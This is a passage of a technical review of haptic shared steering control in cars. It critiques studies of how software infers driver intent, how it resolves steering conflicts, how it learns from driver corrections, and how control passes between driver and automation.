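w = (1/T) · ∫ τ·v dt

T is the length of the period, τ is either the driver's torque at the wheel or the motor's, and v is the car's sideways speed. They call w "pseudo-work". It is positive when the torque points the way the car is moving sideways and negative when it points the other way.

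From the two values, the software estimates who holds the initiative and whether the two intentions agree. The driver holds the initiative if the driver's value is at least −0.2, and the motor is not opposing the movement if its value is at least −0.1. Without sensor noise, both limits would be zero. The combinations give four states, one of which has two versions:

| State | Driver's torque | Motor's torque | Example |
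|---|---|---|---|
| I: driver-led, cooperative | With the car's movement | With the movement | The driver steers back to the middle of the lane and the motor helps. |
| II: driver-led, uncooperative | With the movement | Against it | The driver pulls out to overtake and the motor pulls back. |
| III-a: system-led, cooperative | Against the movement | With it | The motor brings a drifting car back, and the driver lets it turn the wheel. |
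| III-b: system-led, uncooperative | Against the movement | With it | The motor moves the car towards a cyclist, and the driver tries to hold the wheel. |
| IV: passive | Against the movement | Against it | Near the end of a lane change, both straighten the car while it is still moving sideways. |

The sensor can't distinguish the two versions of state III. In both, the torque at the driver's hands opposes the movement, but in III-a this is because the arms have inertia and damping, and in III-b it is because the driver is resisting. Only the muscle torque differs. So the method can identify a driver who is winning against the motor, but it can't separate a losing driver from a passive one, and it is probably more important for the software to respond to the losing driver.

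The definitions also give an awkward result if the driver beside the cyclist holds the wheel so firmly that the car runs straight ahead. The car's sideways speed is zero, so both values are zero, however hard the driver and the motor push against each other. The software then reports state I, driver-led and cooperative. It reports the same state when a driver has let go of the wheel on a straight course.

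Nishimura and colleagues tested the method in a desktop simulator, on a straight road at 60 km/h. Drivers had to overtake slower vehicles while a lane-keeping system pulled them towards the middle of their lane. In state II, the software weakened the pull, and once the pull fell to 30% of its normal strength, the software classified the driver as wanting to change lanes. Five men aged 22 or 23 took part in each of two scenarios.

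In the recordings Nishimura and colleagues show, the software moved to state II as the car began to leave its lane and adopted the new lane a few seconds later. Drivers still had to push first, and in the scenario with longer overtaking manoeuvres their torque peaked at 2.3 newton metres on average, compared with 1.8 without assistance. The study had five drivers, so this difference could be chance.

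The same men also drove with a simpler rule that doesn't use torque and switches lanes when the car is less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line. It worked almost as well. On straight stretches, the men strayed less from the middle of the lane with this rule in one scenario (0.11 metres against 0.22) and about as much in the other. Nishimura and colleagues prefer their own method because the motor's torque changed more smoothly, and because under the simpler rule a driver who approaches the line and then decides to stay would feel a sudden pull into the next lane.

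Every driver in this test intended to change lanes and had practised doing so with the system. The experiment included no potholes, startling torques or sensor noise, and Nishimura and colleagues do not count correct and mistaken judgements. The results support the claim that the method can follow a deliberate lane change on a straight road, but leave open whether it can reject an unintended push.

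### Grip and muscle activity

If software could estimate how stiff a driver's arms are, it could distinguish a relaxed driver who wants a large change from a tense one who wants a small change. Sensors in the steering wheel rim could measure grip force, which earlier research links to arm stiffness. But Hilte (2017), in *Adaptable Haptic Shared Control based on Grip Force*, points out that drivers may grip harder either because the task has become more difficult and they want more help, or because the guidance is in the way and they want less.

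Drivers can also be tense when there is no automation to disagree with. In the simulations in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), a tense driver steering without assistance strayed at most 0.25 metres from the intended path, while a relaxed driver strayed up to 0.35 metres. A driver may therefore tense up just to steer more accurately.

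Hilte used a joystick instead of a steering wheel. Eighteen people steered a dot along a winding path on a screen while a motor guided the stick towards the middle. Where an obstacle blocked the middle, they had to push against the motor to get round it. Their average torque against the motor ranged from 1.9 newton metres for small obstacles to 3.1 for large ones. Despite this clear physical conflict, they gripped the stick only slightly harder than when they steered without guidance, with 11 to 12 newtons compared with about 10. The sensors could not measure below 10 newtons, so they may have missed small changes.

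The result changed when a tighter grip weakened the guidance. People then squeezed with 30 to 38 newtons and had to push with only about 1 newton metre of torque. They squeezed about as hard for small obstacles as for large ones, which Hilte compares to using a button with a high and a low setting. He had told them beforehand which kind of guidance was active, and they had practised with it. Grip force therefore worked well as a learned command but poorly as a spontaneous sign of disagreement. A driver who first encountered such a system in an emergency would not know the command.

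Muscle signals can reveal tension before it becomes movement. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020), ten young men drove through a double lane change in a simulator at 50 km/h while wearing an armband that recorded electrical activity through the skin of the dominant forearm. More muscle activity weakened the motor's pull in one version of the guidance and strengthened it in another.

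With the version that weakened the pull, drivers ended the first lane change an average of 0.28 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 0.41 metres with the opposite version and 0.44 metres with no guidance. This might suggest that software should treat tense muscles as a request for weaker guidance.

The muscle readings don't support this. Activity stayed at about 8% of each driver's maximum and did not differ significantly between conditions. At 8%, the first version leaves the guidance at 92% of full strength, and the opposite version gives only 8%, so the experiment mostly compared strong guidance with almost none. A fixed strong pull gave 0.34 metres, not significantly different from the 0.28 metres of the version that weakened. The motor also guided drivers through the lane change they had been asked to make, so they had little reason to disagree with it.

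An armband has practical drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues had to calibrate it for each person and measure their strongest grip beforehand. Overall muscle activity also doesn't show which way a person wants to go. The child in Benderius's experiment tensed the muscles that close the hand and those that open it, in both arms, without necessarily wanting to go in any particular direction.

### Gaze and context

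Where a driver is looking can help the machine interpret a push on the wheel. A driver who has been checking the mirror and then pushes the wheel to the right is probably changing lanes. If the driver was reading a message when the motor started to turn, and pushed back within a fifth of a second, the push is probably a reflex. The software can also record when the motor began to pull, so it could treat an opposing push in the next few hundred milliseconds as more likely to be a reflex than one at another time.

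*Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review of the field, discusses gaze as a possible way to infer what a driver intends and avoid conflict. It also reports that drivers' gaze correlates less with their steering as the automation takes more of the control, so gaze may be least useful in the cars that intervene most. The review also describes a lane-keeping system that estimates from blinking how sleepy the driver is. A sleepy driver's steady pressure on one side of the wheel is more likely to be the weight of an arm.

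Where drivers look does not show what they have noticed. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads* gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake but has missed a vehicle in the blind spot that the automation has detected. This driver may well have glanced at the mirror, and is pushing on the wheel deliberately. Software that combined torque, grip and gaze could correctly conclude that the driver wants to pull out, but the driver would still be steering towards the other vehicle.

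## What should the machine do when the driver pushes back?

Once the software has correctly concluded that the driver beside the cyclist is pushing on purpose and wants the car further left, it still has to choose a response. *Towards Explainable Robots* (Izadi, 2022) describes three options for when a driver and an automated system steer for opposite sides of an obstacle. The automation can push less and let the driver steer, push harder and take over, or change its own path to match the driver's. The software could also treat the push as evidence of what the driver prefers and plan differently next time.

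Suppose the automation's path leaves a cyclist 1.25 metres of room and the driver wants to leave 1.5. If the motor holds firm, the car passes somewhere in between and the driver has to strain against the wheel. If the motor yields, the driver gets close to 1.5 metres with little effort, but the motor still pulls towards its original path. If the software changes the path, the motor helps the driver leave 1.5 metres. If the software learns, the next cyclist gets more room before the driver pushes.

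### Holding firm

A motor with a fixed stiffness pulls equally hard at a given distance from its target, whether the driver is relaxed, startled or insistent. The same push always meets the same resistance, so a driver can learn how the wheel behaves. A firm motor can also complete a necessary swerve when the driver stiffens in surprise, as the emergency steering experiment suggested.

The disadvantage of holding firm is that the driver has to do all the adjusting. In *Who's the Boss?* (2019), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues tested shared steering with a motor of constant stiffness. Izadi, whose experiment builds on theirs, blames the constant stiffness for the drivers' poorer performance when the automation was at fault. The driver and the machine can also deadlock in front of an obstacle if they are equally stiff.

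A designer could make the wheel's resistance depend on the danger, so that it is soft in the middle of the lane and stiff near the edge. The driver could then easily override the automation in small disagreements about the path, and would meet strong resistance only when the car is about to leave the lane.

### Yielding by softening the motor

The controller that Izadi and colleagues simulated adjusts its firmness to the driver. Every tenth of a second, the software looks two seconds ahead and works out how to change the motor's stiffness and damping so as to keep a certain cost as low as possible. With damping left out, and with squares to measure the size of each part, the cost at any moment is

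J = (|K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A| − ε)² + (K_H·θ_H − K_A·θ_A)²

K_H·θ_H is the torque the driver's arms would apply to a straight wheel, and K_A·θ_A is the torque the motor would apply to it. ε is the torque a safe manoeuvre needs. The first part of the cost grows as the combined torque moves away from ε, and the second grows with the difference between the driver's torque and the motor's.

In the earlier example, the driver aims 0.2 radians to the left, the automation aims 0.2 radians to the right, and both have a stiffness of 5 newton metres per radian. If a safe manoeuvre needs 0.5 newton metres, the two torques cancel, leaving the total 0.5 short, and they differ by 2. The cost is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. If the automation's stiffness falls to zero, the driver's 1 newton metre is 0.5 more than needed and the difference shrinks to 1. The cost then falls to 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so the software lets the driver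 steer.

In the simulation, too, the motor became less stiff when the driver and the automation had opposite goals. This ended the deadlock, and the torque between them was much lower than with a fixed stiffness. When Izadi and colleagues raised ε, the simulated conflict grew. The motor's damping also changed during conflict, for reasons they were still investigating.

When the driver and the automation agreed on which way to steer, the motor tended to match the driver's stiffness, because the second part of the cost function is smallest when the two torques are equal. A driver who agrees with the automation and relaxes may therefore get less help, although many drivers would relax because they were happy to let the motor do the steering.

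The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. The vertical bars remove the direction of the combined torque, so half a newton metre to the left and half a newton metre to the right count as equally safe. That suits an obstacle in the middle of an empty road, which a car can pass on either side, but not a cyclist at the edge of the lane. The formula also trades safety against agreement with the driver. If the driver applies no torque and the manoeuvre needs 0.5 newton metres, the formula is minimised when the motor supplies only 0.25. Izadi and colleagues describe their method as minimising the fight while guaranteeing safety, but a guarantee would require a limit that the software must not cross.

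Their simulation gave the software ε, the driver's intended angle and the driver's stiffness. For later tests with people, they planned to estimate the stiffness from grip force and to infer the intended angle by asking drivers to follow a set path. Assuming that ε is known may be the most demanding of the three assumptions, because once the software has the torque needed for a safe manoeuvre, much of what it and the driver might disagree about is already settled.

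### Which conflicts call for yielding?

Izadi, Ghasemi and Karimi Shahri (2020), in *Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework*, define four types of conflict, and conclude that the motor's stiffness should change in different ways for different types. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, also work with four situations. These depend on whether the driver and the automation have the same intention, and on whether control should move towards the driver or towards the automation. In Izadi's simulations, the direction of that move depends on whether the driver is steering strongly enough to avoid the obstacle:

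| | Driver's steering is strong enough | Driver's steering is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Same intention** | The motor softens and leaves the steering to the driver. | The motor stiffens and completes the manoeuvre. |
| **Opposite intentions** | The motor softens and gives way. | The motor stiffens and steers against the driver. |

The motor softens or stiffens depending only on how strongly the driver steers. The driver's intention affects how much the driver and the motor then push against each other. The simulations represent strong steering as stiff arms, so the motor overrides a driver who disagrees but holds the wheel loosely.

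To produce this behaviour, Izadi and Ghasemi use a cost function with three weighted terms: the gap between the wheel's angle and the driver's intended angle, the gap between the wheel's angle and the automation's target, and the torque between the driver and the automation. In one of Izadi's simulations of a driver whose steering was too weak, the weights were zero for the driver's intended angle, 0.8 for the automation's target and 0.2 for the torque.

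In these three terms, the automation's own target replaces the separate torque for a safe manoeuvre. If the software has not detected the cyclist, its target does not account for the cyclist, and a heavier weight on that target makes the motor steer towards the cyclist more firmly. The controller can therefore protect a passive driver from an obstacle the automation has detected, but it cannot independently check the automation's plan.

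Computing power is not the main obstacle. Izadi ran the calculation on two inexpensive microcontrollers, one with a clock speed of only 16 megahertz. The slowest run took 1.38 milliseconds, within the 2 milliseconds available.

### The test with 27 drivers

*Quantifying the performance of an adaptive haptic shared control paradigm* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2022) examines whether the method helps real drivers who disagree with the automation. Izadi's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven drivers aged 22 to 45 steered a simulated vehicle at a constant 13 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles on its centreline. They could see each obstacle from 40 metres away, about three seconds before they reached it. The screen showed which side to pass on and whether to grip the wheel tightly or loosely. At six of the ten obstacles, the automation steered toward the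 opposite side.

The drivers tried three versions of the controller. In the assistive version, the software gave the driver's intended angle nine times as much weight as its own target, so the motor tended to yield to the driver. The active-safety version reversed these weights. In the adaptive version, the weight on the driver's intended angle ranged from 1% when the grip was loosest to 99% when it was tightest.

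With two runs per driver, each version faced 540 obstacles. The drivers hit the following numbers of them:

| Situation | Assistive | Adaptive | Active-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, tight grip (108 obstacles) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Same side, loose grip (108) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite sides, tight grip (162) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Opposite sides, loose grip (162) | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Izadi gives the total for the adaptive version as 4 hits, or 0.7%, but the four counts add up to 6, or 1.1%. That is still fewer than the 12 hits with the assistive version and the 15 with the active-safety version. The adaptive version's whole lead over the assistive one comes from obstacles where the driver and the automation agreed. Drivers hit none of 216 such obstacles with the adaptive version, 7 with the assistive and 6 with the active-safety version. When the driver and the automation disagreed, drivers hit 6 of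 324 obstacles with the adaptive version, 5 with the assistive and 9 with the active-safety version.

So I don't think the collision counts support Izadi's conclusion that the adaptive version performs best overall in resolving a conflict, but some of the other measurements do. When driver and automation disagreed, the car's greatest clearance beyond a safety margin averaged about 1.5 metres with the adaptive version, just over 1 metre with the assistive one, and less than half a metre with the active-safety one. Drivers also began to move aside earlier with the adaptive version, by about a tenth of a second at most.

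Five of the six collisions with the adaptive version happened when drivers held the wheel loosely and steered for the opposite side from the automation. This fits the design, in which the motor stiffens when the grip is loose because Izadi assumed that a loose grip justifies low confidence in the driver. But these drivers held the wheel loosely because the experimenters had asked them to. Hilte found with a joystick that people may grip only slightly harder during a physical conflict, so the motor could also stiffen against real drivers who had received no such instruction.

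The forces in the experiment were also small, so drivers hardly had to strain against the motor even when they may have wanted to steer elsewhere. The peak torque between the driver and the motor averaged between 0.017 and 0.055 newton metres, depending on the version and the situation. If Izadi's units are right, even the highest of these averages is what a 30-gram weight would produce if it hung from the side of the wheel. The light spring that Griffiths and Gillespie used could pull about fifteen times as hard.

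The software also did not have to work out what the drivers wanted, because it calculated each driver's intended angle from a path around the side shown on the screen. The experiment therefore tests how well a controller handles a disagreement that the experimenters have already identified for it, but not whether it can recognise one in ordinary traffic.

### Choosing a path that drivers like

If the motor resists less, the driver can override it more easily, but has to do so again at the next bend. If the motor keeps pulling towards a path that the driver dislikes, it may be better to change the path. This is difficult in many guidance systems because a single calculation determines both the path and the force.

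Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, call an older system of this kind "meshed". It predicts where the car will be 0.7 seconds later, compares that with the middle of the road, and turns the difference into a torque. An engineer cannot change the path it follows without also changing how its force feels. They compared it with the Four-Design-Choice Architecture, developed in Delft, which separates four choices:

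1. **Reference path.** The line that the automation follows, which can be a line that human drivers would take.
2. **Strength of feedback.** How hard the motor pulls when the car is off that line or pointing away from it.
3. **Level of support.** How much torque the motor adds in advance to help the driver steer through a bend, even if the car is exactly on the line.
4. **Level of haptic authority.** How stiffly the wheel resists leaving the automation's preferred angle.

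The guiding torque in their version is

T = K_fb·(K_s·Δs + K_ψ·Δψ) + K_ff·δ_R

Δs is the car's distance from the reference path, Δψ is its heading error, and δ_R is the steering angle the path requires. K_fb, K_s and K_ψ set the strength of the feedback, and K_ff sets the level of support. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation, and support to one who shows the way.

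Scholtens and colleagues first recorded how sixteen people aged 23 to 28 drove through bends in a simulator without help. They fitted a model to the average of these drives and used the model's path as the reference. The same people then drove the same kind of bends at 24 metres per second with the new controller, with the meshed one, and alone. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the driver and the controller applied torque in opposite directions.

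Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new controller than with the meshed one. The drivers' own torque was 3.2 times lower than with the meshed controller and 2.8 times lower than when they drove alone. But they did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying than either alternative. Scholtens and colleagues take the lower torque as a sign that drivers accepted the guidance. It might also mean that some drivers let the motor steer, as an inattentive driver would.

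The new controller changed both the reference path and the level of support, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Scholtens and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the support, because the feedback torque was about as strong in both controllers. They left the fourth choice, authority, at the wheel's normal stiffness, so the results don't show what happens when the wheel actively resists being turned away from the automation's target angle.

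Matching the reference path more closely to what drivers do does not always reduce conflicts. The path was within 0.04 metres of the drivers' average in right-hand bends and within 0.17 metres in left-hand ones, but there were more conflicts in the right-hand bends. In left-hand bends, the reference path began slightly towards the inside. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that this let drivers cut the bend as they intended, after which they were willing to follow a path that was not their usual one. The first movement of the wheel may matter more to drivers than the exact line through the bend.

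Drivers also differ in how they take a bend. In his master's thesis, *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, Ghys (2020) gave drivers with two different cornering styles four reference paths: the centreline, their own usual path, the average path for their style, and the average path for the other style. Their own path consistently produced less conflict. Drivers who adapted to the guidance also had little conflict when they followed the average path for their style. Whether a path was more efficient or safer in theory made no difference to how well drivers accepted it.

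Ghys also tested two levels of support. The higher level reduced conflicts by up to 87% compared with the lower one, and drivers consistently rated it better. This fits Scholtens and colleagues' explanation of their own result. Marcano and colleagues likewise conclude from their review that including a model of the driver helps reduce steering conflicts.

These methods change the plan before the driver objects. They work for a preference that a driver shows at every bend, such as cutting the corner a little, but they can't help a driver who wants to leave more room for a particular cyclist, because the reference path comes from earlier drives, when that cyclist wasn't there.

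### Changing the plan during the drive

JTEKT, a Japanese steering supplier, has developed a way for drivers to change the car's planned path while it is driving. Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, divide the task into three layers. The interaction layer controls the steering so that driver and automation can both act on it. The arbitration layer determines how the motor responds to the driver, depending on whether driver and automation are meant to collaborate, compete or interact in some other way. The inclusion layer feeds the driver's intention into the software that plans the path.

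In a post about the work, the researchers compare the driver and the automation to two people carrying a desk, who settle by feel who leads and which way to go. Izadi and colleagues use much the same comparison. In the cyclist example, the driver would hold the wheel a little to the left. The arbitration layer would let the wheel move, and the inclusion layer would shift the planned path to the left, so the motor would no longer pull the car back. Because the whole plan changes, the software can also adapt the car's speed to it, which isn't possible with a motor that only softens its pull.

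Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023) describe the driver's part as holding, steering and releasing the wheel while the automation stays on. They criticise the usual arrangement, in which the driver's steering overrides and interrupts the automation, because it gives the impression that the automation can replace the driver.

The framework solves the problem of how a driver and the automation can steer together once something else has decided how cooperative the motor should be. The traffic and the driver's condition should determine whether the automation collaborates or competes with the driver, but the researchers assumed that this decision was already available. When the driver and the automation disagree, making that decision is often the hardest part of resolving it.

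Changing the planned path to match the driver's also removes a warning, because the wheel no longer resists. When the motor holds firm or softens, the driver can still feel that the automation has calculated a different line. If the driver is pulling out towards a vehicle in the blind spot, the software has to decide whether to include the driver's intention before it changes the plan, because the driver would feel no resistance afterwards.

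Several drivers tested the system in a real car, and the researchers report that it allowed smooth joint steering with less effort. Real-car tests are valuable because most studies of shared control use simulators, as Marcano and colleagues found. However, the test was not independent, since JTEKT is developing the technology under the name Pairdriver. According to the ETH Board's *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged*, Nakade is both a JTEKT researcher and a doctoral student at EPFL, a Swiss university where his co-author Jürg Schiffmann heads a laboratory.

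### Learning from a correction

Even if the automation adapts its plan to the driver during the drive, it may return to its old path at the next cyclist. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan (2017) observe that robots usually treat a person's push as a disturbance and resume what they were doing when it ends. They propose that the robot treat the push as information about how it should have been doing the task.

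In their method, the robot chooses its movements by minimising a cost made up of several features, such as its distance from a table or from a person. Each feature has a weight. When someone pushes the robot, the software works out the path that the person seems to want and compares its features with those of the path it had planned. It then changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

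The number α determines how much the robot learns from one push. If the push reduces a feature, the person probably dislikes that feature more than its current weight implies, so the robot raises the weight.

In an example with invented numbers, a car in the middle of its lane passes the cyclist with 1 metre to spare, and the software treats 2 metres as ideal. Its cost has two features: the square of the car's distance from the middle of the lane, with a weight of 3, and the square of the shortfall from 2 metres, with a weight of 1. The cost is lowest when the car moves 0.25 metres to the left, which leaves a gap of 1.25 metres.

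The driver pushes the car another 0.25 metres to the left, which widens the gap to the cyclist to 1.5 metres. The lane feature rises from 0.0625 to 0.25, and the cyclist feature falls from 0.5625 to 0.25. If α is 2, the weight on the lane falls from 3 to about 2.6, and the weight on the cyclist rises from 1 to about 1.6. At the next cyclist, the car leaves 1.38 metres without any push. If the driver corrects it to 1.5 again, the gap after that is 1.44 metres. Each correction brings the car closer to what the driver wants, so the next correction is smaller.

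Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with a robot arm. Their results suggest that the robot did its task better and that people needed less effort to correct it. A car is a harder case because learning the wrong thing from a driver could endanger other people.

The nearest equivalent in the steering research, *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2023), also adjusts weights. Driver and automation adapt to each other, and over repeated encounters they develop shared knowledge that Izadi and Ghasemi call a convention. One pair might settle on the automation giving way, and another on the automation passing the obstacle on the side the driver chose. According to Izadi's dissertation, the software learns by trial and error how to weight features such as avoiding a collision and staying on the road. The method resolved conflicts in simulation,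 but the simulated drivers also followed a mathematical cost function, which real drivers may not do.

In the more recent *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), Xu, Hou and colleagues let a person nudge a robot arm while it carries on with its task. The software keeps the arm's original behaviour and uses the corrections to learn a separate adjustment, which it adds on top. In a car, this separation could make a bad lesson easier to remove, though a robot tipping a book upright or fitting a belt has more chances to fail harmlessly than a car in traffic.

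### Learning the wrong lesson

If the software learns from a push that the driver didn't intend, the mistake can have a lasting effect on how the car behaves. Suppose the weights are back at their original values, and a tired arm drags the car 0.25 metres to the right as it passes a cyclist, leaving a gap of only 1 metre. The same rule cuts the weight on the cyclist from 1 to 0.125. At the next cyclist, the car leaves a gap of 1.04 metres, even if the driver's hands are relaxed. If the motor had yielded to the arm without learning from it, the effect would have ended when the driver lifted the arm.

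A smaller α would make each mistake less serious, but the driver would have to repeat deliberate corrections more often. The software could also wait for several similar pushes before it changes anything. This would filter out a single accidental push, but not the pressure from an arm that rests on the same side of the wheel every day.

Deliberate corrections can mislead the software too, because one movement changes several features at once. Suppose the cost function also includes the distance from oncoming traffic. A driver who moves left for the cyclist brings the car closer to the opposite lane, so the software may conclude that the driver cares less about oncoming traffic. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot identify the one feature the person most likely meant to change and update only that feature's weight.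 The robot can still pick the wrong feature, but in their user study people taught it better this way, especially when they had to change several features.

The machine can't distinguish a deliberate correction from an accidental one if the driver's reason is missing from its model. Suppose the driver moves right, towards the cyclist, to make room for an oncoming lorry whose load sticks out into the lane. If the software has no feature for the load, it treats this correction like the one from the tired arm and learns the same thing from it. The car will now pass every cyclist too closely, even though the driver was right to move over this time.

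*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan, 2018) proposes that a robot check how well any combination of its existing weights could explain a push, and learn little from the push if none explains it well. In a study with people and a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. The check would probably not help with the lorry, however. The driver steered to the middle of the lane, just as someone who cared only about being in the middle would, so the software would find an explanation that fits the push well but is wrong.

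A designer could set a minimum value for the weight on the cyclist. The car would then keep a minimum gap whatever it learned, and a driver with a good reason to pass closer would have to push against the motor each time.

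## How can a driver accept, refuse or reverse a transfer of control?

A driver who has to push against the motor each time the car passes a cyclist may decide to steer alone. The driver may also have to take over because the automation can't handle what lies ahead. Drivers can respond to a proposed transfer partly through the wheel, but some responses involve no force on it.

### What yes, no and silence feel like

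Suppose the automation is steering and issues a takeover request before roadworks. The driver accepts by taking hold of the wheel and supplying the torque the road requires. A driver who refuses leaves the wheel alone, but so does one who is asleep or hasn't heard the request. Pushing the wheel hard to one side wouldn't express a refusal either, because a driver who does that is already steering.

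When the automation starts to take over from a driver who is steering, the driver can accept by relaxing and letting the motor turn the wheel, or by letting go. The driver can refuse by holding the wheel still or pushing back. A driver who hasn't noticed the takeover and is holding the wheel loosely will also let it turn, as a driver who accepts would.

| Who would steer next | Acceptance | Refusal | Silence |
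|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | Steady torque that keeps the car on its path | Little or no torque | Little or no torque |
| The automation | Little or no torque | Torque against the motor | Little or no torque |

Drivers can therefore use steering force to clearly accept a takeover request or clearly refuse a takeover by the automation. Applying no force looks like refusing the request in the first case and consenting to the takeover in the second.

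Some designs treat a lack of force as permission for the automation to steer. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, use a virtual spring to return the car to the automation's path if the driver lets go. This is convenient for a driver who has just steered around roadworks and wants the automation to carry on. The controller that Izadi and Ghasemi simulated also shifts authority to the automation when the driver's steering is too weak, but that driver may have been steering alone and not have agreed to the transfer.

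### Why a limp grip is ambiguous

A loose grip on the wheel is hard to interpret, even if the software has registered who is supposed to steer next. After a takeover request, a driver with a loose grip may be waiting for the motor to stop applying force, or may be following its pull to get a feel for the road. The driver may also believe that the automation is still in control.

Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, found signs of this last belief. They put 16 drivers in a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation drove for five minutes while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either a recorded voice asked the driver to take over, or the driver did so unprompted after 280 searches. To take over, drivers put their hands on the wheel and pressed a button. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds,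 they steered with strong lane keeping, with milder assistance against leaving the lane, or with no help.

When the lane keeping was strong, drivers who had started the transfer themselves applied about 46% more torque than drivers who had responded to the voice. With mild or no assistance, the torque hardly differed. Maggi and colleagues consider two explanations for the lower torque after a voice request. Drivers may have been using the time to look around, and they looked at the road ahead somewhat less, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation Maggi and colleagues think is more likely is that drivers assumed whoever had started the transfer was in charge of the steering.

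If this is right, these drivers had pressed the button to accept control and then let the motor steer. When manual driving directly followed strong lane keeping, half of the participants strayed more within their lane in the trials that the voice had started.

The drivers who took over unprompted were also better prepared. They took 9.5 seconds on average to request control, compared with 5 seconds after the voice prompt, and held the wheel for longer before pressing the button. They took over only because they had reached the set number of searches, not because they disagreed with the automation. Their extra torque shows that they were actively steering, but people who take over because they distrust the system may steer differently.

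### Switching at once or gradually

The simplest transfer is an immediate switch, as in traded control. In *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve*, Sonoda, Wada and Okada (2021) explain why this can disturb the steering even if the driver is ready. In a bend, the motor's torque balances torque from the road that would otherwise straighten the wheel. If the motor's torque suddenly disappears, the road's torque starts to straighten the wheel.

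Suppose the motor stops while holding the wheel with 2 newton metres of torque, and the wheel, motor and hands have a combined inertia of 0.1 kilogram square metres. Without damping, the wheel will turn nearly 6 degrees in the first tenth of a second, before the driver can deliberately respond.

Using force to switch off the automation can also make the wheel jump in the direction the driver is pushing. If it takes 2 newton metres to turn the automation off, the driver's arms are still pushing that hard when the opposing torque disappears. The wheel jumped this way in Benderius's recordings when the motor stopped.

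Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, insert a period of haptic shared control between automated and manual driving. In their simulator, this significantly reduced instability in how fast the wheel turned during a transfer. They point out that this instability can occur even when drivers have been watching the road.

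Van Dintel's (2019) master's thesis, *Highly Automated Driving*, compared a switch with a shared transfer for avoiding an obstacle. Thirty drivers sat in a moving-base simulator and played Angry Birds on a touch screen while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. Every minute and a half or two minutes, a stationary vehicle appeared in their lane. A beep and a flashing icon gave them either 5 or 7 seconds to take over and change lanes. Each driver did this ten times with each kind of transfer.

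In the switching version, a steering torque above 2 newton metres or a press on the brake turned the automation off. In the shared version, the same actions reduced the automation to guiding the driver through the lane change. The driver could stay in this mode, pull a lever to return to full automation, or press a button to drive manually.

With shared steering, the drivers moved clear of the obstacle's path earlier and had lower sideways accelerations. Each driver's path also varied less around their own average, which is partly to be expected because the motor guides every lane change along the same kind of curve. However, the drivers left less room between the car and the obstacle. They rated the two versions about equally useful and satisfying.

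Drivers hit the obstacle four times with the switch and once with shared steering, but these counts are weak evidence about which is safer. In all five cases the driver failed to react in time, and both versions worked the same way until the driver reacted. Drivers also faced more urgent situations with the switch. Because of a logging error, 45 of the 150 takeovers meant to give them 7 seconds gave only 5, and van Dintel analysed these with the urgent ones.

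With 5 seconds' notice, drivers took about 2 seconds to react, which left 3 seconds before the obstacle. The motor's lane change was designed to take 4 seconds, so the motor was still guiding the car through it as they passed the obstacle, while the drivers tended to want a sharper lane change. The opposing torques were significantly larger than with 7 seconds' notice. These drivers had accepted the transfer but disagreed with the path, and van Dintel proposes adapting the path to the urgency.

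He also cites an experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda in which a shared transfer kept the car steadier than automation that shut off at the moment of the request. The shared transfer had no significant advantage over a switch that waited for the driver to act. Some of the apparent benefit of a gradual transfer may therefore come from keeping the automation on until the driver takes over.

A longer guided transition can help drivers handle the driving that follows. In the Leeds experiment, drivers had to change lanes after the transition, sometimes with another car in their blind spot. They crashed half as often after a 15-second transition as after a 2-second one, and about a third less often than after a 7-second one. The simulator showed the road on a single screen, which made the other car hard to see, so the effect may be smaller in a real car. Strong guidance also made drivers work harder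 when they had chosen to take over. Maggi and colleagues would therefore use strong guidance only for transfers that the automation starts.

### A gradual transfer, step by step

A gradual transfer in which the driver can object at any point needs at least five steps:

1. **Proposal.** The car signals who would steer next.
2. **A small change in guidance force.** The motor pulls slightly more if the automation is taking over, or slightly less if the driver is.
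3. **The driver's answer.** The software measures whether the driver follows the motor, resists it or supplies the missing torque.
4. **A rise or fall in authority.** The transfer continues if the driver accepts it, and goes back if the driver objects.
5. **Confirmation.** The car signals who is steering now.

In an example with invented numbers, a driver is steering along a straight road at 50 km/h and the automation is about to take over. At full strength, the motor will have a stiffness of 10 newton metres per radian, and its target is the straight-ahead position. The software treats driver torque above 0.5 newton metres against the motor as a possible objection, and as a real one if it lasts 0.3 seconds. Halfway through the transfer, the driver sees a pothole and turns the wheel 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees) to the left.

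| Time | Motor stiffness (N·m/rad) | Driver's torque against the motor (N·m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 | 0 | A tone and a light announce the transfer. |
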